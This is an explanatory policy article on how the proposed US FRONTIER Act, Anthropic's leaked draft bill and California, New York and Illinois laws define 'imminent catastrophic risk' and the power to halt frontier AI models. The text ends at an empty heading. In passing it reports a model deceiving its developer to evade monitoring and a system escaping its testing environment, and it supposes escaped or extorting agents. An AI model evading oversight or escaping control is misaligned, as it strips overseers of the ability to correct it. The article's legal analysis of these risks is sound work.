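# Defining imminent catastrophic risk from a frontier AI model in legislation

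## What is an "imminent catastrophic risk", and why would a law need the term?

"Imminent catastrophic risk" is a term from AI legislation that members of the US Congress proposed in 2026. It describes when the federal government could order a company to stop developing, releasing or using one of its most powerful AI models. The main bill to use the term is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July with four colleagues from both parties. The bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and an official must show that a model fits this definition to use the power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, no federal official may restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way.

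### Which models and which companies

In ordinary speech, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind the leading chatbots and coding agents. A statute needs a definition that an official can check, but capability is hard to measure, and nobody knows it for certain before a model exists. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns from data, is easier to measure. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and an auditor can compare it with the records afterwards. It is also a rough guide to capability, since models trained with more compute have tended to be able to do more.

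The FRONTIER Act defines a "foundation model" as one that learned from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to many tasks. It becomes a frontier model once its training has used more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take about four months. The count includes later rounds of training as well as the first, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

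The bill treats compute as only a stand-in for danger. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, must set the compute threshold to best capture the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. The Under Secretary must review the threshold at least every two years, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware, but may only raise it. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to allow reductions too. A dangerous model just below the threshold would escape the whole bill, including its emergency power.

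Developer size, by contrast, determines which developers must meet the expensive duties. The bill has three tiers, and developers in each higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who falls in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
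| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), an outside body that assesses the developer's safety measures continuously |

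Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, described its target as "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, press release from Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). He said start-ups should spend their time building technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape". A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier, so a laboratory that spent billions but sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier. The emergency power, however, applies to every frontier developer, whatever its tier or revenue.

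### Standing duties and the power to stop a model

Most of the bill consists of standing duties, which apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. The central duty is to have a safety framework, in which a large developer must set out how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it protects the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) from theft, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it in-house. An auditor then checks whether the company follows its framework. Breaches can cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

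Duties of this kind give the government information and, over time, put pressure on companies, but they do not shut down a model. For example, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which covers theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to get round monitoring. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced system had broken out of "its own developer's testing environment" that week. If an escape like that counts as loss of control, the developer must report it to the government, but whether the government may then halt the model depends on a separate test.

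The emergency power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model for a limited time, without waiting for the ordinary procedure of rulemaking, audits, corrective action and lawsuits. That procedure can take months or years, partly because it gives the company a chance to respond and the government a chance to find out that it was wrong. An official who skips it may act on weak evidence to shut down a product that thousands of businesses rely on. Legislators who grant such a power usually tie it to a trigger, a condition that must be met before anyone can use it.

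Catastrophic risk alone would be a poor trigger for an emergency order. In the FRONTIER Act the term means, in short, a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The standing duties are written on the assumption that some models on the market will carry such a risk. An IVO checks whether the developer has reduced it far enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. If the same risk were also enough for an emergency order, the Secretary could halt a model that had passed its assessment the week before. The trigger therefore depends on how near the harm is as well as how bad it would be, and only the word "imminent" expresses the requirement that it be near.

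A hypothetical case shows why it matters how a law defines this risk. A company tests its new model and learns that, with the safety filters off, it can guide a biology student through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. The filters catch nearly all such requests, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has tried to use the model this way.

Suppose the law lets the Secretary act on "a risk of serious harm". The Secretary could halt this model tomorrow, but could also halt almost any other capable model, and might pick one whose developer's chief executive had just criticized the president. A judge could do little about it, because the wording fits every case. Now suppose the law requires "an attack in progress that will kill more than 50 people within days". The model will not meet that test until somebody has made the virus. By then, switching off the model would save hardly anyone,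 so officials will probably never use the power.

### Six legal terms

Arguments over the trigger quickly become arguments over who applies it and how, which involve several legal terms. A *finding* is an official's formal written conclusion, with facts and reasons, that a legal condition is met. An *injunction* is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A *temporary restraining order* is a short injunction that a judge can grant very quickly, sometimes before hearing the other side, to keep matters as they are until a proper hearing. The *burden of proof* is the duty to persuade the decision-maker, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. *Deference* is the weight a court gives to an agency's judgment instead of deciding the question afresh. *Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject.

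The two main proposals differ on who must first find that a risk is imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary makes the finding, and the company can then contest the order at a hearing where the Secretary bears the burden of justifying it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, a rival draft from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, would require the government to first show a court that the risk was imminent. The term would have different effects under the two proposals, because an official with a deadline would apply it in one and a judge hearing lawyers for both sides would apply it in the other.

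### How the phrase reached Congress

The phrase appeared in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that it already provided for licensed IVOs, outside assessors that could refer violations to the US Attorney General and to state attorneys general. Referral was optional unless the matter involved imminent catastrophic risk, in which case the IVO had to make it.

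Critics objected to the draft immediately, though not to that phrase. It would have preempted, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

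Obernolte and Trahan reworked the draft's part on frontier models and introduced it on 23 July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They kept the mandatory referral, gave the IVO 72 hours to make it, and directed it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could now respond with an emergency order. They also narrowed the preemption of state law to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Even so, Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of state law the clause is meant to preempt.

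The bill has made little progress. In early September, LegiScan's bill-tracking entry, *US HB9925* (2026), showed only a referral to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and then Science, Space, and Technology. It listed no markup (the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it) and no text later than the introduced version. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. By early December, there was no news of an amended text or a floor vote.

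Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October, after the company had been showing it privately to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), citing Politico, says the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The harm would have to be on much the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department instead of obtaining a licence, and would have the same 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

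Safety advocates criticized the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it "much weaker" than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might leave the government less able to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the text put the company's published policy framework into legislative language because policymakers had wanted to see what that would look like, and that it left out some things Anthropic would like in law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), disagreed. He regards a circulated draft as a request, and thought this one suggested that Anthropic would settle for too little. Stanciuc reported that by 20 October the company had said it would revise the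 text.

No replacement draft was publicly known by early December, but on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes it as the second part of a September essay that called for a slowdown in AI development. Amodei (2026) offers "an early outline" of legislation built on five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better AI systems on their own), and pacing the frontier as a whole. Judging by their names, none of the five is an emergency power to stop a particular model.

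Amodei spoke about the leaked draft on 7 December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, that the result fell short of a formal bill, and that he had not read it. He said the team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document and had made the preemption language too broad. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would join the company's lobbying in person, in Washington and in the states. EconoTimes does not report him calling the condition for blocking a model a mistake.

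## How bad must the harm be to count as catastrophic?

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53, keeping that law's numbers and nearly all of its wording. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation.

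The bill's definition has several elements besides the 50 casualties and the $1 billion, and a risk must meet all of these to count as catastrophic. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, whether its developer is building, storing, using or releasing it. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control.

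### Foreseeable risk and material contribution

The bill defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could anticipate it, and material if it is large enough to affect a sensible decision. The risk from a model that can guide a biology student towards a dangerous virus is foreseeable once the developer's own tests have shown that ability, but the risk of an accident that no test or expert pointed to is not. Filters that catch nearly every dangerous request reduce the risk, but the bill does not specify how small it must be to no longer count as material.

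The bill also does not settle whether a tiny chance of an enormous disaster is material. Suppose one model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a one in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills ten million. The incident is a hundred times more likely, but its expected toll is 0.06 deaths, compared with 100 for the pandemic. The bill directs an IVO to consider both probability and magnitude, but the definition of catastrophic risk does not. A Secretary could therefore call the pandemic risk material, and the developer could reply that it is too unlikely to be material.

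A model can materially contribute to a harm without being its only or main cause. If terrorists release a nerve agent, the model has materially contributed if it solved a chemical problem they had been unable to solve, but not if they used it only to translate a rental agreement for their van.

Because the definition covers storage, a model can count even if its developer never released it, for example when thieves copy the weights from a badly guarded server. But the definition covers only frontier models, so the same nerve agent attack falls outside it, no matter how many people die, if the model that helped was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

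### More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so an incident with 20 deaths and 35 serious injuries would meet the threshold, but one with exactly 50 deaths and no injuries would not. The bill does not define a serious injury. The casualty and property damage tests are separate, so an attack that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property would meet neither.

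Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of equity does not count. Malware that destroys $1.2 billion worth of industrial equipment and data meets the definition, but malware that destroys $300 million worth does not, even if the victim's market value then falls by $5 billion. The bill does not state whether lost revenue, such as that of an airline that cannot fly for a week, is a loss of property.

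The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for compute and company size, but only Congress could change the figures for harm. The bill does not index the $1 billion figure to inflation. At 3% inflation a year, $1 billion would be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years, so this half of the test would slowly become easier to meet.

### Harm from a single incident

Without the single-incident rule, almost any popular product would qualify. If a billion people use a model and it contributes to a serious injury for one in ten million of them each year, the total is 100 injuries a year, far fewer than ladders cause. The rule leaves such harms to product liability, consumer protection and other laws on everyday dangers. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's legislators also adopted the rule, revising the RAISE Act to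 specify harm from a single incident when they amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law.

The FRONTIER Act does not define "incident". Suppose an AI agent, working without supervision, extorts $6,000 each from 200,000 people over two months, for a total of $1.2 billion. The Secretary could call this one incident, because one agent carried out one plan. The developer could call it 200,000 incidents of $6,000 each. Now suppose 300 unconnected gangs each use the same model to steal $4 million. The total is the same, but the developer has a much stronger argument that these are separate incidents. If a model releases a computer worm that copies itself across thousands of companies and destroys their data, the damage is easier to count as one incident, because a single release caused all of it.

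This matters more for AI than for most products, because thousands of copies of a model can run at once with the same flaw. They may fail the same way in thousands of places on different days. Each failure can be small enough for the victim's insurer to cover, and the Secretary might never be able to add the harms together.

### Help with weapons

The federal and state texts differ most on weapons. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) cover "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The FRONTIER Act covers assistance "that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons.

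The state test depends on how skilled the help is, and the federal test depends on whether people can get it elsewhere. Suppose a model helps a novice work out why a virus culture keeps dying, using facts that are all in textbooks. This is the kind of help an expert would give, but under the federal wording the developer could argue that the help is public because the facts are. The government could answer that a novice can't go to a library to have their notes checked and the mistake found.

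Both the federal and the state texts exclude any risk from information that is publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The definition therefore does not cover a model that recites a published paper, but it probably covers one that assembles findings from forty papers into a working protocol, since the protocol does not exist anywhere else in a similar form.

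The reference to foundation models prevents a developer from citing a rival's chatbot as the public source. But the federal weapons clause does not similarly limit what counts as publicly available assistance. If anyone can already download an open-weight model that gives the same help, a developer could argue that its own model's help is publicly available too. On that reading, the first company to release a dangerous capability openly would weaken the case against every company that later released a model with the same capability.

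Adding cyber weapons closes a gap in the state laws, which count a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. Suppose a gang directs a model step by step as it builds malware, then uses the malware to destroy $2 billion of equipment. The California and New York definitions probably wouldn't cover this, but the federal one would, provided the model's help was not publicly available.

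### Crimes without a human in charge

The second kind of conduct has no meaningful human oversight or intervention, and is either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An agent that decides on its own to blackmail hospitals by locking their records meets this description, but it would not if a criminal read and approved each step, although the cyber weapon clause may cover that case. An employee who approves 500 actions a day without reading them is a case between these two, and officials would have to decide whether such oversight is meaningful.

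The list of crimes does not include negligence. Suppose an agent runs a city's water plant without supervision, misreads a sensor and fatally poisons 60 people. This is one of the more obvious ways for an AI system to kill that many people at once, but the risk of it is probably not a catastrophic risk under the bill. Murder and assault generally require intent or something close to it, and the bill does not explain how to judge a model's intent. The agent also did not attack a computer or escape its operator's control.

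Two further exclusions apply to all three kinds of conduct. One removes lawful activity of the federal government, so an American military strike planned with a frontier model could count only if it were unlawful. The other removes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. For example, a train crash caused by faulty signalling software would not count because a model had written the passenger announcements. California's legislators added exclusions of this kind, along with the one for equity value, while considering SB 53, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

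### How other laws define the harm

The American texts agree on the numbers and differ in what the model must do.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Level of harm | What the definition covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Before House committees | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Non-public help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; cyberattack or listed crime without human oversight; evading control |
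| California SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Same | Same, but weapons help must be "expert-level" and cyber weapons are not listed |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Same | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Same | Virtually identical to California and New York |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Discussion draft; company has promised revisions | Same figures | Biological weapon, cyberattack, or escape from the developer's control |
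| EU AI Act ("systemic risk") | In force | No figure; a significant impact on the EU market | Effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois went further on enforcement, becoming the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

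The table's entry for Anthropic's draft is based on press descriptions of the conditions for blocking a model. Those descriptions don't mention chemical weapons, nuclear weapons, or crimes such as extortion, so the draft appears narrower than the FRONTIER Act.

The EU AI Act has no equivalent of the 50-person threshold. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread widely, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because so many people use the models or because of their foreseeable effects on health, safety, rights or society. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that the EU regime covers disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and harm to the environment, and that it applies to more models and more kinds of harm than any current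 US state law. A model that manipulated voters across a continent could pose a systemic risk under the EU Act without posing a catastrophic risk under any of the American texts.

A definition without numbers leaves more to the judgment of the official who applies it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes another American framework for attaching duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability to the term "severe risk" without defining it. A developer then cannot tell in advance which of its models the duties cover. The problem is worse when the definition governs a power to halt a product, because a court reviewing the order would have little to measure it against.

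### Loss of control

Evading control, the third kind of conduct in the FRONTIER Act, fits poorly with a threshold measured in casualties and dollars. A model that copies itself out of its developer's systems meets the definition if the copies disable hospital equipment, killing more than 50 patients, but not if they do nothing after the escape.

The Secretary would not have to wait for deaths, since the definition concerns risk, but someone would have to forecast what the escaped model was likely to do. Epidemiologists can estimate a virus's death toll from past outbreaks, but there are hardly any comparable events for an escaped model. The forecast would also depend on what the model pursues, how many copies it makes and which systems it reaches. Many people worry most that nobody could switch the system off again, which is neither an injury nor a loss of property. Mowshowitz similarly rejects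 comparisons with workplace and chemical hazards, arguing that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He includes permanent loss of control over the future among those mistakes.

For reporting purposes, the bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if it causes no harm. But to halt a model that had escaped and hurt nobody, the government would have to show that the foreseeable consequences exceeded 50 casualties or $1 billion. The RAISE Act requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury, and the California committee's analysis describes a similar narrowing of SB 53's incident categories to cases of actual harm.

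Removing the figures for loss of control would instead make the definition too broad. It covers evading the control of either a developer or a user, so it would arguably include a coding agent that keeps working for ten seconds after its user tells it to stop.

AI systems that speed up AI development are even harder to fit under a harm threshold. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework named this as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control, according to Quartz (2026). Yet the same framework recommended a definition in line with SB 53, which has no clause for this category (Anthropic, 2026). Faster research does not injure anyone directly, so a regulator would have to link it to some later attack or escape. Hashim, who is otherwise critical of Anthropic's draft bill, says it handles automated AI research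 and containment failures better than the FRONTIER Act does. However, the casualty and damage figures still apply in the draft's test for blocking a model, according to Stanciuc.

### Are the numbers too high?

California's thresholds have changed since 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047. That bill was stricter than SB 53 and covered "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) reports that Newsom vetoed it, objecting that even "the most basic functions" of large systems would have to meet strict standards. An early version of SB 53 then set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law lowered the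 number of people to 50 and kept the $1 billion figure.

These figures served a disclosure law. According to the committee's analysis, the early version of SB 53 set no particular standards for a developer's safety plans and only required the developer to explain whether and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. If the threshold in such a law is too high, companies leave some dangers out of their reports. In the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the same figures help determine whether the government may stop a model, so a threshold that is too high prevents the government from using that power.

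Anthony Cimino of Anthropic defended the draft's numbers after the leak. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he said they came directly from California law, did not absolve companies of liability, and did not restrict the government's other tools, but he also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". His point about other tools is only partly reassuring, because Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. Liability can compensate people after an attack, but it doesn't stop a model from running.

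Mowshowitz thinks complaints that the thresholds are too high are valid, and were just as valid when California adopted the thresholds. He describes the thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. He says opponents of a lower threshold used to win by describing everything it might cover. He argues that the balance of power has since changed, and that real events such as the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, now provide concrete examples.

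There is still a case for a high threshold, since a lower one gives an official more chances to halt a widely used model by mistake or out of spite. But how much the exact figure matters depends on the danger. It makes little difference for a contagious virus, because one that could kill 40 people could usually kill thousands, so a model that helps to make it would meet a threshold of 50 deaths or 500. The figure matters much more for cyberattacks and escapes, since many of them would do real but limited damage. If a model had broken into five companies and cost each of them $50 million, the total of $250 million would be a quarter of the required amount, even if all five break-ins counted as one incident. The Secretary would have to show that much greater harm was both foreseeable and close.

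## What do the current bills mean by "imminent"?

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Present" and "impending" describe the risk, and a risk can exist today even if the harm is years away. The definition therefore does not require the deaths or damage to be close, though most people who hear that a catastrophe is imminent will assume they are.

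The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also does not require harm to be near, because a risk can be foreseeable and material long before any harm occurs. An imminent catastrophic risk is therefore one that exists now or soon will. Neither definition includes a date, a deadline or a reference to the near future.

For example, a company might publish the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The work might also require a machine that novices will not be able to afford for another six years, so hardly anyone is likely to misuse the model this way before then. But the company cannot recall the weights, so the risk exists from the day it publishes them, and the Secretary of Commerce could call that risk present.

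"Impending" means much the same as "imminent", but "present" widens the definition. The drafters may have added it only to cover harm that has already begun. Without it, if an escaped model were already shutting down hospital equipment, its developer could argue that the harm was no longer imminent. But "present" also seems to cover every catastrophic risk that already exists.

### Near harm, existing risk or approaching risk

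Taken literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now or is about to arise, for instance because a company is about to release a model. The ordinary meaning of "imminent" would cover only harm that is likely to happen soon. The table applies each test to a model that can help people make weapons capable of catastrophic harm.

| Situation | Is the harm likely soon? | Does the risk exist now? | Is the risk about to arise? |
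|---|---|---|---|
| The model is on sale with weak filters, and there is no sign that anyone is misusing it | No | Yes | No, it already exists |
| The company has finished the model and will release it next Tuesday | No | Arguably | Yes |
| A gang is using the model to build a cyber weapon and plans to attack on Friday | Yes | Yes | No, it already exists |
| The model is still in training and may become dangerous in a year | No | Arguably | No |

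"Arguably" appears in the table because the bill counts foreseeable risks. If a company plans to release a dangerous model next Tuesday, there is already a foreseeable risk that the release will contribute to deaths. A Secretary who accepts this argument would rarely need to rely on the word "impending", since most risks that are about to arise are already present. The same argument could even apply to a model in early training, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers development as well as use.

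The choice matters most for a model on sale with weak filters. The Secretary can act the same day if an existing risk is enough, but has to wait for some sign that an attack is coming if the harm must be near.

Courts normally follow a statute's own definition, even when it departs from ordinary speech. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a law against retaliation protected only people who met its definition of a whistleblower, which required a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The law did not cover an employee who had complained only to his own company, although most people would have called him a whistleblower. The Secretary could cite this case to argue that "present" should be read literally.

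The developer could argue that nobody would ordinarily describe a harm six years away as imminent, and cite *Bond v. United States* (2014) in support. Federal prosecutors had used a chemical weapons law against a woman who put irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. Read literally, the law's definition of a chemical weapon covered those chemicals. The Supreme Court still ruled for the woman, partly because nobody would ordinarily describe what she used as a chemical weapon.

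### Evidence from the rest of the bill

An IVO, the developer's outside assessor, must refer a model to the Secretary if the model fails to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". A model fails when its catastrophic risk outweighs its expected benefits. The wording implies that some models fail without posing an imminent catastrophic risk, and for those the IVO recommends corrective action instead. This distinction would be hard to explain if every existing risk were imminent.

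But a model that fails because of its catastrophic risk must carry such a risk, and if people are already using the model, the risk is present. Under the literal reading, the extra condition would exclude very little. It might exclude a model that its developer has locked away and does not plan to use or release for a year. Judges try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant, so this clause is good evidence that a risk must do more than exist to be "imminent".

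The rules for supplemental reports raise the same difficulty. An IVO must send one within seven days if, for example, it learns that its earlier approval of a developer's safety measures is no longer valid. The report must assess whether the problem "threatens an imminent catastrophic risk". Under the literal reading, the answer would nearly always be yes for a model in use. The verb "threatens" also fits a risk that is about to arise better than one that already exists, since people usually speak of threatening something that has not happened yet.

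The rule on advance notice also implies that imminence must have something to do with time. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The Secretary may skip this only if "the imminence of the catastrophic risk forecloses such notice and opportunity". The mere fact that a risk exists cannot explain why there is no time to warn the developer.

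However, the notice rule does not show that the harm must be near. A release two hours away would also leave no time for notice, even if the first attack was unlikely for a year. The rule also implies that many imminent risks leave time to warn the developer and wait for an answer. If "imminent" meant "within hours", it would be hard to explain why the bill makes notice the normal procedure.

The strongest support for the literal reading is the rule for ending an order. The Secretary must rescind an order if the activity "would not present an imminent catastrophic risk if the order were rescinded". Suppose the Secretary halts the model in the table that is helping a gang with a cyber weapon, and police then arrest the whole gang. If "imminent" means that harm is likely soon, the Secretary must now lift the order, because no attack is coming. The model would return to the market with the same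 flaw and could help another gang.

The Secretary could then issue a new provisional order only on materially different facts. A second gang might count as a different fact, but the Secretary would have to find it first. If an existing risk is enough, the order can stay in place until the developer has fixed the model, which is probably what most people would want an emergency order to do.

Other clauses also treat the risk as a condition that can be fixed. An order must describe any corrective action that could end the imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary may limit a restriction to periods when particular safeguards are missing. Better filters can remove a risk even when nobody has planned an attack. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. Renewable orders suit a lasting defect better than a single approaching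 event, though they could also cover a threat that persists for months.

The literal reading also makes it hard to get an order rescinded, because a developer would have to show that the risk was no longer foreseeable and material. An IVO can approve a model with a material risk if the benefits are larger, but the test for an emergency order doesn't consider benefits. A developer could therefore satisfy its IVO completely and still be unable to get the order lifted.

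No reading of "imminent" fits all of these clauses. A judge who wanted one that fits most of them would probably require some event to be close in time, but might count a release or a theft as well as an attack. Under that reading, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model just before its release, but might not be able to stop one that had been on sale for months. The Secretary would have to choose a reading before any judge did, possibly in a hurry. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to that choice while the order was provisional, a period of up to 45 days.

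### A wider power for the Secretary, a narrower one for everyone else

The definition also limits other officials, including the President, because the FRONTIER Act makes an emergency order the only federal means of restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If every existing risk counts as imminent, the Secretary has broad power over catastrophic risks, and almost no other official can act on them. If the harm must be near, other officials can still act against more distant dangers where older laws allow it.

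Those older laws can be powerful. On 12 June, before the bill was introduced, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public (Bullock (2026), *Congress Should Do Something*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, takes no side on whether the decision was wise, but objects that officials relied on potentially questionable authority and that the company had no due process.

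If the bill had been law at the time and "imminent" had been read to mean that harm was days away, officials could have called the danger serious but not imminent and still used export controls. Anthropic would then have had none of the protections the bill gives a company when the danger is imminent, such as an expedited hearing or the 90-day limit. Under the wider reading, the company could have sued, arguing that officials had used the wrong procedure.

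A developer therefore has reasons to argue for both readings. It would want a narrow reading if the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order, and a wide one if another department tried to stop the same model under a different law. Its lawyers would need to be careful what they wrote in the earlier case, because it could be used against the developer in the later one.

### Anthropic's draft bill

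Anthropic's draft bill uses "imminent" alongside "foreseeable" in its test for blocking a model. It uses the phrase "imminent enumerated risk" for the reports that outside evaluators must make, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Politico. An "enumerated" risk is one on the bill's list, so the word doesn't indicate how soon the risk must be.

Hashim's article examines the blocking power in some detail but mentions no definition of "imminent". If the draft does not define the word, a judge would start from its ordinary meaning, which is "about to happen". A risk must exist in some sense before anyone can foresee it, so "imminent" would have to add a further requirement. The draft's phrase is almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but without "present or impending" it would probably be harder to satisfy.

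Journalists have already given the draft different meanings by placing "imminent" differently. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model found to "imminently risk killing or injuring more than 50 people". Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) describes people "at risk of imminent serious harm or death". Novara Media's wording requires the harm or death to be near, while Bloomberg's leaves open whether the harm must be near or only the risk of it. Neither outlet was trying to interpret a statute, but their readers would get different ideas of when the government could act.

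Anthropic's own policy framework from June used "imminent" for a narrower purpose. It said there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and set out several options. Under one, an agency could act if a risk assessment or an independent evaluation found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", even with the model's safeguards in place. The harm would not have to be near. The agency could then fine the developer, prohibit it from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

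Imminence was only a reason to act faster. If policymakers required the agency to go through the courts, imminent catastrophic risks could justify a fast-tracked lawsuit or a temporary restriction that would end unless a court upheld it. The leaked draft, by contrast, lets the government block a model only if the risk is imminent.

In the earlier example, a model is on sale with weak filters and there is no sign of misuse. Under that option in the June framework, an evaluator could report a significant risk, and the agency could seek a restriction through an ordinary lawsuit. Under the leaked draft, the agency would probably lose unless it could show that an attack was coming. According to Bot Mutiny, an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented the framework's proposals. On this point, though, the draft is much narrower than one of the framework's main options.

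### Earlier AI bills

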